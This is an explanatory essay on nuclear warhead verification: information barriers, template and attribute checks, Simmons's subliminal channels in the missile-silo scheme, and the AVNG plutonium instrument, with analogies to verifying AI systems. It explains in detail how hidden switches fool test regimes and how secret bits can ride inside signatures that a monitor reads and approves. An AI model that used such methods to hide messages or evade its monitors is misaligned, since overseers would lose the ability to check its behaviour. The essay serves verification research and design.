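# Information barriers and authentication in nuclear warhead verification, and what they show about verifying AI systems

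## Why one measuring device must satisfy two rival states

Nuclear warhead verification means checking, under an arms control agreement, that an object a state presents as a nuclear warhead, or as part of one, is what the state declares it to be. The state that owns the object is the host. The inspector, also called the monitoring party, checks the declaration and may be a rival state or an international body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspector needs a measurement of the object, but the host cannot reveal one because the radiation that identifies a warhead also carries information about its design. Since the late 1980s, weapons laboratories have worked on instruments that measure the item in full but display only a yes or a no. Both sides then have to trust the same instrument, and each has reason to suspect the other of tampering with it. Researchers face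 a similar problem when they want to check AI systems without exposing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone could copy to obtain it.

### From counting missiles to measuring warheads

The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, mostly avoided the problem. Their main purpose was to prevent a surprise strike that would disarm the other side, and a warhead in storage could not be used in one. Negotiators therefore counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and dealt with warheads only through agreed accounting rules (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, 2026).

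Inspectors did use radiation detectors under one of these treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the two apart by their neutron signatures, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. The task was fairly easy because both missiles were known types and inspectors only had to identify which one was present, without having to establish that an object in a sealed container was a genuine warhead.

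A future treaty may well require inspectors to verify warheads themselves. It could limit all warheads, including short-range weapons and those in storage, and inspectors cannot count stored warheads by counting missiles or bombers. Warheads are also much smaller than missiles, so satellites are less useful. Mistakes matter more as stocks fall. Mayhew and colleagues judge that a ten per cent error matters far more with 100 warheads than with 4,000, and that after complete disarmament one or two hidden weapons could have strategic consequences. A state that wanted to cheat could hand in a dummy for dismantlement and keep the real weapon.

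No such treaty is close. New START, which capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no negotiations are under way and that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November, have promised only "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks."

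### What the radiation gives away

A modern warhead contains several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both emit gamma rays and neutrons, which pass through the casing and reach a detector a few metres away. Each isotope (a form of an element with a particular number of neutrons) emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a good gamma-ray detector can measure the isotopic composition of the plutonium. This distinguishes weapons-grade plutonium from the plutonium in ordinary reactor fuel. The plutonium in American and Russian weapons has at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. Neutron counts, combined with the isotopic data, give the mass of the plutonium.

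In *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control*, Kane, Lemley and colleagues (2000), physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, described how moving a detector with a narrow field of view along a container's axis would also give the dimensions of the parts inside and their distance from the container's ends. They proposed timing neutrons over a flight path of about a metre to find their energies. Oxygen, nitrogen and carbon in the weapon's high explosive produce features at known energies in the spectrum, which an analyst can use to estimate the explosive's thickness.

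An inspector with good instruments could learn what the core is made of, how much of it there is, how large it is and what surrounds it, without opening anything. The host most wants to hide these same facts. In an *Arms Control Today* article on British and Norwegian research into warhead verification, Persbo and Bjørningstad (2008) identify the mass, configuration and isotopic composition of a warhead's fissile part as the sensitive data.

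To exclude fakes, an inspector needs the best data available, according to an analysis by Kane and colleagues. They use the phrase "naive hope" for the early idea that a detector could be too crude to pick up secrets but good enough to recognise a warhead. The Trilateral Initiative's working group looked for a technique of this kind and found none, Thomas Shea recalls in a sidebar to Persbo and Bjørningstad's article. Shea ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, a joint effort with Russia and the United States from 1996 to 2002.

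The host has two reasons to refuse access. The first is national security, since an inspector from a rival nuclear power might use what he saw to learn how the host's weapons work. The second is legal. Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the nuclear-weapon states may not "assist, encourage or induce" any non-nuclear-weapon state to make nuclear weapons. Persbo and Bjørningstad point out that the wording does not settle whether an accidental leak counts as assistance, or whether revealing information about non-nuclear components would be a breach. On the strictest reading, they think, the risk of admitting international inspectors would probably be too great. Shea extends the obligation to dealings with the IAEA. The treaty also means that a host could not solve the problem by choosing to share its secrets. Inspectors from other nuclear-weapon states ease the legal difficulty,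 but they come from the countries to which the host is least willing to reveal its capabilities.

Persbo and Bjørningstad conclude that some uncertainty has to be acceptable, and their conclusion holds for every scheme since. An inspector might expose a fake with fairly high certainty, but to prove a warhead genuine he would have to open it and compare it with a clear guide, which no host will allow.

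### Attributes and templates

Laboratories have developed two ways to reduce the measurement to an answer that both sides have agreed in advance to share.

An attribute is an agreed yes/no property of an item. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, give "more than 2 kg of plutonium" as an example. The threshold is public, but the measured mass stays secret, and the inspector learns only whether the item exceeds the threshold. Kane and colleagues list six attributes that specialists had suggested for plutonium: its presence, isotopic ratio, mass, age since the last chemical purification, whether it is oxide or metal, and whether it sits symmetrically in its container.

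The weakness is in the thresholds, which both sides have to negotiate openly and which have to fit weapons of many designs. A narrow range reveals roughly what the weapons contain, but a wide one may pass a lump of plutonium that was never part of a weapon. Some of the most telling properties, such as the width of a component, cannot become attributes because any useful value for them would be classified. Uranium is also hard to detect because the low-energy gamma rays of uranium-235 are easy to shield, and Kane and colleagues took uranium's absence from the list as a sign of trouble.

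A template is a reference item, or a stored measurement of one, with which the inspector compares other items. The instrument reports a match or no match. Nobody has to agree on the true values, so the tolerances can be tight, and even the dimensions of internal parts can enter the comparison. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) note in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that the Trusted Radiation Identification System, built at Sandia National Laboratories, uses only 16 numbers, the gamma-ray counts in 16 energy bands. It descends from equipment that Pantex, the American weapons assembly plant in Texas, has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in their containers. A crude measurement may therefore be enough, at least for templates. Glaser and colleagues also cite experiments in which such matching could work without revealing classified information.

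Templates have a different weakness, which is that the comparison is only as reliable as the reference item. If the host supplied a dummy as the "golden warhead", every later dummy of the same make would match. The usual remedy, described by Yan and Glaser, is for the inspector to pick the reference item at random from the declared arsenal, for instance from missiles on duty. Kane and colleagues justify this by presuming that at least some of the weapons at deployment sites are working ones, which is sensible, though an inspector cannot confirm it by measurement. The template must then be stored between inspections where the inspector cannot read it and the host cannot alter it. The method therefore depends on chain of custody, meaning the seals, surveillance and records which show that nobody has altered or exchanged an item or device.

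Yan and Glaser report a general view that template systems are harder to cheat and suit a regime with many items of one type, while attribute systems suit mixed items with similar features. Attribute systems also have the advantage of storing no secrets between inspections, and the inspector can test them on unclassified material. Both kinds need an information barrier between the detector and the inspector.

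### Two criteria, each easy alone

An information barrier is the hardware, software and procedures that let only an agreed, unclassified result out of a measurement of a secret item. In *Information Barriers*, Close, MacArthur and Nicholas of Los Alamos National Laboratory trace the idea to the early 1980s, before the term existed. Six countries with gas centrifuge technology wanted the IAEA to check their uranium enrichment plants without learning how the centrifuges worked. The resulting monitor sat on the pipes outside the centrifuge hall and stored nothing. In "show" mode, inspectors saw every number while they calibrated it on a test pipe. In "hide" mode, used for real inspections, it displayed only one of a few fixed messages, such as "low-enriched uranium confirmed".

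Later barriers for weapon components kept this division under the names open mode and secure mode. They also added shielded cabinets and a watchdog circuit that wipes the memory by cutting the power if anyone breaches the enclosure. Their designers chose to measure as accurately as possible and hide the data afterwards. Close and colleagues argue that a deliberately blurred measurement might leak less but would produce more false conclusions.

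*Information Barriers and Authentication* (MacArthur and Wolford, 2001) sets two requirements for an information barrier. It must release no classified information to the monitoring party, and the monitoring party must be convinced that the unclassified output accurately represents the classified input. Certification is the process by which the host gains confidence that the device meets the first requirement, and authentication is the process by which the monitoring party gains confidence that it meets the second.

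Either criterion is easy to meet if one ignores the other. Strict access control, which is widely used, protects the host's secrets because the host locks the instrument away and lets nobody near it. A sealed box with a green lamp wired permanently on would protect them perfectly, but the inspector would learn nothing from it. Ordinary safeguards practice meets the second criterion, which is to convince the inspector. When the IAEA checks civilian nuclear material, its inspectors watch the detector signals, the intermediate results and anything else that raises their confidence. Inspecting a warhead this way would convince them, but it would also reveal the secrets the host needs to protect.

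The conflict is somewhat milder because the two sides worry about partly different parts of the machine. According to MacArthur and Wolford, the host worries most about the enclosure, the data barrier that feeds the display, and the component that compares the measurement with the threshold, while the inspector worries most about data acquisition, analysis and display. But most of what the inspector needs to examine is inside the enclosure that the host needs to keep shut.

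### The hidden switch

Testing the device thoroughly before use is not enough, even if the inspector brings unclassified plutonium of known mass and composition, runs the instrument in open mode, and checks that the numbers are right. Tolk (2007), a specialist at Sandia, explained why in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, a briefing to a Norwegian study group on disarmament. A hidden switch is a concealed feature that lets an adversary make the equipment work correctly during testing and give altered results in actual use. Performance testing will not detect it, because the equipment has no fault during the test.

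Repeating the test does not help, because every test run differs from an inspection in some way, and any difference, such as the mode of operation, the object or the date, could trigger the switch. The inspector also cannot recognize the false result when it appears, because he would need to know the correct result for that warhead, and the barrier is designed to hide the data he would need to determine it.

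The inspector therefore has to look inside the device. Tolk lists these ways to check it: buying parts anonymously so that no adversary can tamper with them in advance, comparing chips with a trusted copy by X-ray and microscope, reading all the source code, checking cryptographically that the installed software matches a trusted version, and taking randomly selected devices to a laboratory for tests that often destroy them. Tolk notes that once a device has measured a sensitive item, the inspector can no longer take that device away for laboratory tests. From then on, the inspector relies heavily on tamper-indicating seals and enclosures.

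Certification further limits the inspector's access. The host tests for stray radio, electrical and acoustic emissions, and for side channels, which are unintended routes by which information escapes. Tolk gives the example of counting time. A short count would suggest a stronger source, even if the display showed only a green light. The old enrichment monitor used a statistical test designed to reach its decision in the minimum time, so its running time presumably revealed some information about the source. Once the host has certified the equipment, only trusted personnel may be alone with it. Each of these precautions is reasonable, but each gives a suspicious inspector more reason to think the device was altered in his absence.

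MacArthur and Wolford thought one device could be open enough for inspectors to trust and closed enough to protect secrets, provided that the inspecting side has a say in the design from the start. They argue that some choices help the inspector without weakening secrecy, such as an open mode, measurements of reference sources, and electronics in separate modules. Others, such as using several types of computer in one system or including functions it does not need, can make it almost impossible to authenticate. They also list required access controls as harmful, though these easily met the first criterion. They give no worked example of a system that gets the balance right, and two of their three helpful choices, the open mode and the reference sources, are forms of performance testing, which would not reveal a hidden switch.

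## The missile-counting scheme whose signatures could carry secret messages

An inspector who trusts a device must also be able to trust its messages, which cross territory the host controls. In 1978 the United States was considering a scheme that would let the Soviet Union count American missiles from Moscow, using devices that signed every report so that nobody could forge one. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, found that the signatures could also carry hidden messages revealing where the missiles were, which the United States needed to keep secret. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the study of such hidden channels to this case.

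The United States feared that a surprise attack could destroy its land-based Minuteman missiles in their silos. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a proposal to use giant trucks to move 100 missiles at random around a field of 1,000 silos. Observers would be unable to tell a loaded truck from an empty one, so Soviet planners would have to destroy all 1,000 silos to be sure of hitting the 100 missiles. The press called this the missile shell game. But the Soviet Union would also need evidence that the field held no more than 100 missiles, and random checks at the silos seemed too inaccurate, according to Klaus Schmeh's 2018 article on ScienceBlogs.

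Checking whether a silo holds a missile is much easier than measuring a warhead. The result is one bit, full or empty, and the measurement reveals nothing about how a weapon works. The hard part was sending that bit to Moscow in a form both sides could accept.

### Authentication without secrecy

Sandia had already worked on this problem with the two countries' roles reversed. Simmons recalls in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that in the early 1970s the laboratory had to authenticate data from seismic stations meant to check Soviet compliance with a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. Engineers would put the seismometers in a steel tube and concrete it into a borehole, so that the instruments themselves would probably register any tampering. The data still had to leave Soviet territory, so American analysts had to be able to reject a forgery. Soviet officials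 had to be able to read everything, since a station that sent encrypted data could also send home other intelligence. Simmons thinks this was the first application to need authentication without secrecy.

Cryptographers use "authentication" more narrowly than warhead inspectors do, to mean that the receiver can be confident who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. This requires the message to contain something the receiver already expects. In an example from Simmons (1985), *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the sender adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit message and encrypts all 64 bits together. The receiver accepts the resulting cipher only if it decrypts to something that ends in 16 zeros. A forger who picks a cipher at random has one chance in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, of having it accepted.

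In 1972 the only available systems used a single secret key for both encrypting and decrypting, so anyone who could check a message could also forge one. The Soviet side could have invented seismic data if it had the key, but could not have ruled out a hidden message without it. Simmons and two colleagues settled on a compromise in which the station would send its data unencrypted, followed by a short encrypted authenticator computed from all the data, and the Americans would hand over the key afterwards. Soviet officials could then recompute the authenticator and confirm that it contained nothing else. They had to trust the Americans until the key arrived, although changing keys frequently could cut the wait to little more than the delay of a two-way satellite link.

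Public-key cryptography, which appeared in the open literature a few years later, removed the wait. It uses two different keys, and the encrypting key can't feasibly be worked out from the decrypting key. The American station would hold the encrypting key and erase it if anyone tampered with the package. Soviet officials would hold the decrypting key, so they could read every message, and even delay its transmission until they had done so, but could not forge one.

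### One bit from each silo

In the silo scheme, the Soviet Union was the inspector and the United States was the host. Schmeh writes that TRW, an American defence contractor, developed it with the National Security Agency (NSA). He says all the experts had approved the protocol before it reached Sandia, which was to help design the hardware.

Each silo would hold a sealed package containing a sensor, a transmitter, a cryptographic module built by the Soviets and a mechanism to destroy the package if anyone tampered with it. The module would sign with a key the Americans did not have. Before installation the Americans would shuffle the packages, so that Moscow could tell which package was reporting but not which silo it was in. When Moscow sent a query, the package would sense whether a missile was present, sign the answer and send it through an American monitoring facility. The Soviets would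 also supply a serial number and another value for the Americans to enter into the module, presumably so that nobody could replay an old answer. Anderson adds that American equipment would then authenticate the message a second time. If Moscow queried all 1,000 packages and more than 100 reported a missile, the United States would have broken the agreement.

The shuffle protects the missiles only while each package sends a single bit. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 silos, so ten extra bits are enough to identify one silo in a field of 1,000. If every package could add ten bits to its report, Soviet planners could aim at the 100 full silos and ignore the other 900. A smaller leak would work more slowly. With two hidden bits per report, a package could reveal its silo in five reports if it stayed in place.

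To send its position, the package would also need a way to detect which silo it was in. Neither Anderson nor Schmeh explains how it could do so after the Americans had shuffled the packages, so a complete attack would have needed some further mechanism in the Soviet hardware.

### Two valid forms of one message

The Americans expected to catch any extra content by decrypting each message and checking that it contained only "missile" or "no missile". Simmons saw that every message could pass this check and still carry hidden information.

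In Simmons's simplest case, there are two secret encrypting keys where the host believes there is one. The keys turn the same message into two different valid ciphers, but the host's key decrypts both to that message. The sender uses one key to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. The receiver decrypts the cipher, encrypts the message again with each secret key, and sees which result matches the original cipher. The host finds the message he expected. Simmons called this a subliminal channel because it operates in full view of someone who cannot detect it.

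According to a reader of Schmeh's post, Simmons refers to Michael Rabin's public-key system. An example with small numbers shows how its signatures can carry secret messages. The signer multiplies two secret primes and publishes the product. To sign a number, he finds a second number whose square, divided by the product, leaves the first as the remainder. With large primes, only someone who knows them can do this, but anyone can check the signature by squaring it and dividing by the product. Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so the product is 77, and the message is 4. The valid signatures are 2, 9, 68 and 75, because the square of each leaves a remainder of 4. The square of 9, for example, is 81, which is 77 plus 4. The signer can use any of the four, so his choice can carry two bits. A receiver who knows the primes can list all four and read the choice from an agreed code. The host gets a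 remainder of 4 whichever signature the signer chose.

In Simmons's first version, hiding bits made forgery easier. In the example with 16 zeros, a second key doubles the number of ciphers that the receiver will accept, so a forger's chance rises from one in 65,536 to one in 32,768. In general, hiding *l* bits in a message with *r* bits of authentication leaves *r* − *l* bits of authentication. Hiding a full silo address would leave six bits out of 16, raising the forger's chance to one in 64. Soviet designers who used this method with a 16-bit authenticator would have made it much easier for the Americans to send Moscow a false count.

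### The prisoners' problem

Simmons presented the idea at the Crypto 83 conference as a puzzle about two accomplices in separate cells who can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden allows this because he hopes to trick one of them with a forged or altered message, but he insists on reading everything because he suspects they are planning an escape. The prisoners know he will try to deceive them, so they agree only if they can authenticate what they receive. To plan the escape, they have to hide their secret messages in the part of each visible message that proves it is genuine.

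In the silo scheme, the United States is the warden, and the prisoners are the Soviet package and the Soviet officials in Moscow. The escape is possible because the warden lets the prisoners authenticate their messages. If he banned authenticators, the prisoners couldn't hide anything in them, but they would also have no reason to believe any message he delivered.

Simmons's first hidden channels were too small for practical use, but at the Eurocrypt conference in 1984 he showed that digital signatures offered far more room. He worked through two recent signature schemes, one of which J. M. Pollard broke within a week of the conference. The other, by Taher ElGamal, survived. In ElGamal's scheme, a signed message is three times as long as the message alone. One third is the message, one third provides the authentication, and Simmons considered the last third wasted.

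The signer chooses a secret number *s* and publishes a prime *p*, a base *g* and the number *k* = *g*ˢ mod *p*, the remainder when *g*ˢ is divided by *p*. To sign a message *m*, he picks a random number *r* that shares no factor greater than 1 with *p* − 1. He computes *x* = *g*ʳ mod *p* and finds the *y* for which *m* and *sx* + *ry* leave the same remainder when divided by *p* − 1. The signature is the pair *x* and *y*. Anyone can check it by confirming that *g*ᵐ and *k*ˣ*x*ʸ leave the same remainder when divided by *p*.

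This check works for every permitted value of *r*, so the signer can use the hidden message as *r*. A receiver who knows *s* recovers the message by computing (*m* − *sx*)/*y* modulo *p* − 1. The hidden message doesn't weaken the authentication, because it takes up the wasted third. The receiver needs the signer's secret key, so he could also forge the signer's messages. That would be a serious drawback between strangers, but the package and Moscow were on the same side.

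Anderson explains a cruder method that uses the Digital Signature Algorithm, a standard that did not yet exist in 1978. The signer keeps trying random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature match the address, which takes about 1,000 tries on average. By 1998, Simmons estimated that the most popular signature schemes could carry a couple of hundred hidden bits, up from a couple of bits at the start.

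The leak in the silo scheme therefore came from the signatures, which the designers had added to make the reports trustworthy. An unsigned report could have been a single bit, with no room for an address, but the Americans could have forged it. Signing the report prevented forgery but made the message long enough to hide something. Simmons concludes that, in general, any redundant information in a message, whether for signatures, authentication or error correction, may offer someone a hidden channel. Designers who want to record an AI data centre's traffic face a similar problem.

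### How much rests on Simmons's word

Anyone can check the mathematics, but the story of the silo scheme comes from Simmons. Anderson and Schmeh both retell his published accounts, so their agreement does not independently confirm the story. Schmeh notes that Simmons wrote his history about 20 years after the events, and that some of its illustrations come from original notes that Simmons no longer understood. Schmeh could not tell from the history how the original attack was supposed to work.

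The treaty background is doubtful too. In Schmeh's retelling, the 1979 SALT II agreement limited the United States to 100 Minuteman missiles. One of his readers objected that SALT II required no reduction in Minuteman missiles, and Schmeh wonders whether Simmons confused the Minuteman with the MX, a later American missile. An article in Science for the People describes a plan to shuttle MX missiles along tracks between protected shelters and also calls it a shell game. Simmons's 1998 summary names the Minuteman and the 1,000 silos but mentions neither SALT II nor a limit of 100. The core of the story has some earlier support in his Eurocrypt paper, where he says he first thought of the channel as a way to cheat in treaty verification schemes, though he does not mention silos.

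We also know the NSA's reaction only through Simmons. According to Schmeh, the agency thought that the method worked in theory but would have been easy to prevent in practice. Anderson, however, writes that the flaw could have enabled the Soviet Union to make a first strike against the Minuteman force. Both judgements may be right, because an easily fixed flaw is still dangerous if nobody has noticed it, and by Simmons's account the experts had already approved the protocol.

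The United States never used the scheme. Schmeh reports that Simmons attributed this to cost, while Anderson says the plan stalled when relations cooled after the American election of 1980. Neither gives the hidden channel as the reason.

### Closing the channel

The NSA's confidence is plausible because a simple remedy exists. Anderson recommends a signature scheme that involves no random choice, such as RSA, published in 1978. With a properly formed key, each message has exactly one valid signature, so the sender has no choice in which to hide anything. The host can check this from the messages alone, without opening the device. But the Soviet side would have had to accept a scheme that the Americans approved. Another of Schmeh's readers, after a quick look at Simmons's article, thought the mistake was to let the Soviets choose their own algorithm in the hope of learning something about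 Soviet cryptography. If that reader is right, it would explain how the flaw survived review.

Simmons continued to work on the seismic stations, where the remaining problem was convincing outsiders that the records were genuine. If the United States held the only signing key, the Soviet Union could dismiss an incriminating record as an American forgery. Sandia's answer was to put several authentication systems in series, one from each party. Each party would build its own equipment, keep its own signing key and share the decrypting key with the others. Nobody could then forge a record unless all the parties colluded, and each party had to trust only the part it had supplied. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons called this a complete technical solution to the problem of trustworthy verification.

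The claim assumes that the data acquisition system already exists and that cheating can happen only through the data, such as by forging, modifying or retransmitting it. Putting systems in series does not remove a hidden message. Anderson describes the same arrangement in the silo scheme, where an American layer went over a Soviet one. The American layer had to leave the Soviet signature intact so that Moscow could check it, and any bits hidden in that signature would have reached Moscow too.

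## The Trilateral Initiative's plutonium measuring system

The silo packages had to sign their reports because the reports crossed territory the host controlled, and the signatures could carry hidden bits. An inspector who reads an instrument in person needs no signature. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA specified an instrument to be read this way. It would make three yes/no checks on a sealed container of plutonium and show each result with a red or green lamp. The checks required data the host wanted to keep secret, so the inspector would see only the lamps and would need a reason to trust them.

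### What the three parties wanted to verify

Russia and the United States both held plutonium they no longer needed for weapons, and they wanted the IAEA to monitor it permanently, but no existing agreement provided for this. Shea recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that in 1993 the United States put ten metric tons of highly enriched uranium and two of plutonium under IAEA safeguards, but could have withdrawn them at will. Ordinary safeguards would also have given inspectors the full measurements, which were secret for plutonium still in the form of weapon parts.

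The simplest option was to wait until each state had converted its plutonium into unclassified forms. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo's *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a history from the verification organisation VERTIC, reports that the working group thought this too modest, and that it would also have been slow and expensive. The group decided against confirming that an item was a warhead of a particular model, or tracking warheads from the moment they left their missiles, because either would put secrets at greater risk. Instead, the IAEA would accept plutonium in classified forms without trying to establish that it came from a warhead.

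That choice made the measurement easier. Attribute tests cannot tell a weapon part from a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium, but that mattered little here because a state that permanently gives up either one loses the plutonium.

In *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (2001), Langner, Hsue and other American, Russian and IAEA specialists list the three attributes: the container holds plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and the mass of plutonium is above a threshold. They leave the threshold open and expect it to vary with the inventory. The version Russia built used 2 kg.

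The ratio test is slightly looser than the usual definition of weapons-grade plutonium. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, a seminar report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, gives that definition as at least 93 per cent plutonium-239. Plutonium with a ratio just under 0.1 contains at most about 91 per cent plutonium-239. Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible* reports that the parties had worked out a method for plutonium but not for uranium when they stopped.

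The IAEA could not measure every container. Shea writes that the working group treated the loss of about one per cent of the monitored stock as a possible strategic change. The group never formally adopted that figure, but used it to decide how many items to sample. If one container in a hundred were false, an inspector who measured 300 chosen at random from a large store would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the false ones, assuming the instrument detects every false container it measures. The specialists also considered cheaper instruments that could screen more of the stock, and simple radiation probes to show that a stored container had stayed in its place.

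### From the container to the lamps

The parties named the instrument AVNG, for attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays. VNIIEF, the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov, built it between 2001 and 2009.

A hydraulic loader moves the sealed container, a drum about half a metre across, into the cavity of a neutron detector. Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues (2005), in *Progress of the AVNG System*, describe the detector as 164 tubes of helium-3 gas in three concentric rings, set in polyethylene, which slows the neutrons so that the gas can absorb them. They calculate that it registers about 30 per cent of the neutrons that plutonium in the container emits. A germanium detector records gamma rays through an adjustable opening in a tungsten shield.

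The gamma-ray spectrum shows whether plutonium is present and gives the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* (Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) explains that the machine compares the radiation of the two isotopes in a narrow band near 640 kiloelectronvolts. Gamma rays of nearly equal energy lose about the same share of their intensity in the container walls, so even thick shielding hardly distorts the comparison.

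The mass calculation needs both detectors. Plutonium-240 nuclei split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, so the electronics count how often neutrons arrive in groups. This count indicates how much plutonium-240 is present, and the isotopic ratio converts that amount into the total plutonium mass. Two of the reference sources made for the machine show why the neutron count alone is not enough. One held 1 kg of plutonium with 17.2 per cent plutonium-240, and the other held 2 kg with 8.65 per cent, so each contained about 173 grams of plutonium-240. Leaving other isotopes aside, the neutron detector would have registered much the same amount in both, although one held twice as much plutonium.

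A measuring computer analyses the data with software adapted from programs written at the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories. It compares the results with the thresholds, erases the data, and passes the three answers to a separate control computer. Optical fibres connect the control computer to a panel of lamps outside the enclosure, one red and one green for each attribute. Razinkov, Livke and colleagues add in *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System* that the control computer requires operators to calibrate the detectors with known sources, then measure an empty container to record the background radiation, before measuring plutonium. They can repeat steps but not skip them.

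### Keeping the data in

The detectors and computers stand in a shielded room of about 3.7 by 2.5 metres, with a second layer of shielding around the electronics. The shielding blocks stray signals that could leak the measurement, and it also has some value for the inspector. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001), by two specialists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, recommends shielding that works in both directions, so that nobody outside can send the machine a command.

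Some signals have to cross the shielding, because operators press buttons and read lamps outside it. The 2001 specification called for as few signal lines as possible, carrying as few bits as possible, each through a data barrier that lets signals pass in only one direction. This prevents data from leaving through a button's line or commands from entering through a lamp's. Operators have no keyboard and can only choose among four kinds of measurement.

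The system keeps measurement data in volatile memory, which is erased when it loses power, and stores its programs in chips that cannot be rewritten. The specification banned hard drives. The mass calculation needs both neutron and gamma-ray results, so the system must briefly hold some secret data. The specialists preferred to run both measurements at once to shorten that time.

Cutting the power therefore erases the data, and the AVNG's watchdog circuit cuts it if anyone breaks in during a classified measurement. The power returns only after the system has gone back to its unclassified mode and a set time has passed. An emergency button also controls the power. VNIIEF added a procedure that clears the memory at the end of each operating mode and after any unexpected event. A backup power supply keeps the machine running while the memory is cleared.

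These protections make the machine harder for inspectors to use. The IAEA had spent years developing interfaces that show an inspector when an instrument is malfunctioning and what is wrong with it. The specification treated such interfaces as unnecessary functions that might leak information, and in secure mode it allowed only a status of "OK" or "NOT OK". *AVNG*, an annotated bibliography from Los Alamos (Smith and MacArthur, 2019), reports that VNIIEF also relied more on software to control access to information than American designers had. That probably made inspectors' work harder, since they have to check all the source code.

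### Open mode and secure mode

The AVNG has an open mode and a secure mode, on the same principle as the old enrichment monitor. In open mode, a screen and a printer show the gamma-ray spectrum, the neutron results and the calculated values for an unclassified source. In secure mode, the screen is absent and only the lamps are visible.

The operator cannot choose the mode, because a mistake could reveal classified information. VNIIEF cut two ring-shaped grooves into the containers that held unclassified test sources, and optical sensors inside the neutron detector check for them. If the grooves are absent, the system stays in secure mode. Razinkov and colleagues note that ordinary wear could not produce such grooves and that they are easy to see.

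Two modes reassure the inspector only if the machine measures the same way in both. MacArthur wrote in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* that an inspector would gain confidence particularly if the computers that acquire the data were "demonstrably independent of the security mode". The designers tried to guarantee this by separating security from measurement. In the 2001 specification, the watchdog and the security switches shared only a power supply with the measuring equipment. In the machine VNIIEF built, only the control computer receives signals from the groove sensors and door switches. According to *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010), information can pass from the measuring computer to the control computer but never back. In the 2005 design, a relay physically broke the connection during a measurement, and the measuring computer restored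 it only after finishing the calculation and deleting the data.

### Whether the equipment can tell what it is measuring

Langner and colleagues wrote that, because of this separation, the measurement equipment in a sense does not "know" whether the data are classified, which assures the inspector that it will behave identically in open and secure modes. They are right about the mode, provided the wiring matches the drawings, because the measuring computer receives no signal that distinguishes open from secure. But it does receive the whole gamma-ray spectrum and all the neutron data, which depend on what is in the container.

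The objects available for testing differ considerably from those an inspector would have to verify. Langner and colleagues write that the best reference materials would come from the inventory, but an inspector could not check such an item independently without learning its secrets. The inspector therefore has to use unclassified materials, which "may be quite unlike the inventory to be verified". The sources made for the AVNG were plutonium dioxide, mixed from the plutonium of two types of reactor, whereas a weapon's plutonium core is metal. Plutonium dioxide emits extra single neutrons when alpha particles strike its oxygen, and a solid piece of metal multiplies its neutrons more than the same mass of powder. Gamma rays also reveal the plutonium's age, which American scientists had measured in the work described in *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian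 Technical Experts*.

Software that holds the full data could therefore distinguish a test source from a weapon part without any signal from the mode switch. The separation prevents the mode from triggering a hidden switch, but the object being measured could still trigger it.

An inspector can measure a reference source in open mode and check every number, then measure the same source in secure mode and check that the lamps agree with them. This would show that the mode does not affect the answer for that source, but the inspector can never make the same comparison with the host's own item.

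The designers had two ways of making tests and inspections more alike. One was to randomise the order of the measurements. If the inspector chooses which item to measure next and when to test, neither the operators nor the software can rely on a fixed pattern, such as reference sources always coming first in the morning. But random order does not hide an item's radiation, so it does not protect against a trigger that depends on the item.

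The other was a pulse simulator, an electronic device that imitates the output of a radiation detector. An inspector could use it to test the electronics without relying on material the host had supplied. Kouzes and Fuller suggest using pulses recorded from a similar system, or a mathematical model, to cover a wider range of values than the physical sources do. The simulator need not imitate reactor plutonium, so it can represent the inspected object more directly. But a perfect test would need the pulses of a real weapon part, which are as secret as the part itself. The simulator also bypasses the detectors, so they would need a separate check.

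### Faults that appeared only in secure mode

Experience with two American prototypes is relevant to the claim that both modes behave alike. The Initiative's specialists saw the first at a workshop at Los Alamos in June 1999. To stimulate discussion, its builders had mixed technical solutions, from standard IAEA software on a desktop computer to a custom microcomputer running minimal software. After the workshop, the specialists were assigned to write the AVNG specification.

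American engineers demonstrated the second prototype in the summer of 2000 at the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration, which was held outside the Initiative but involved many of the same American and Russian experts. The prototype measured six attributes, including the Initiative's three, and took neutron and gamma-ray measurements at the same time. It followed the AVNG specification as far as a demonstration model could.

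Langner and colleagues report that both prototypes developed intermittent problems that occurred only in secure mode. The engineers spent a great deal of time looking for the causes, because neither machine gave any diagnostic information in secure mode and the problems went away when they switched to open mode.

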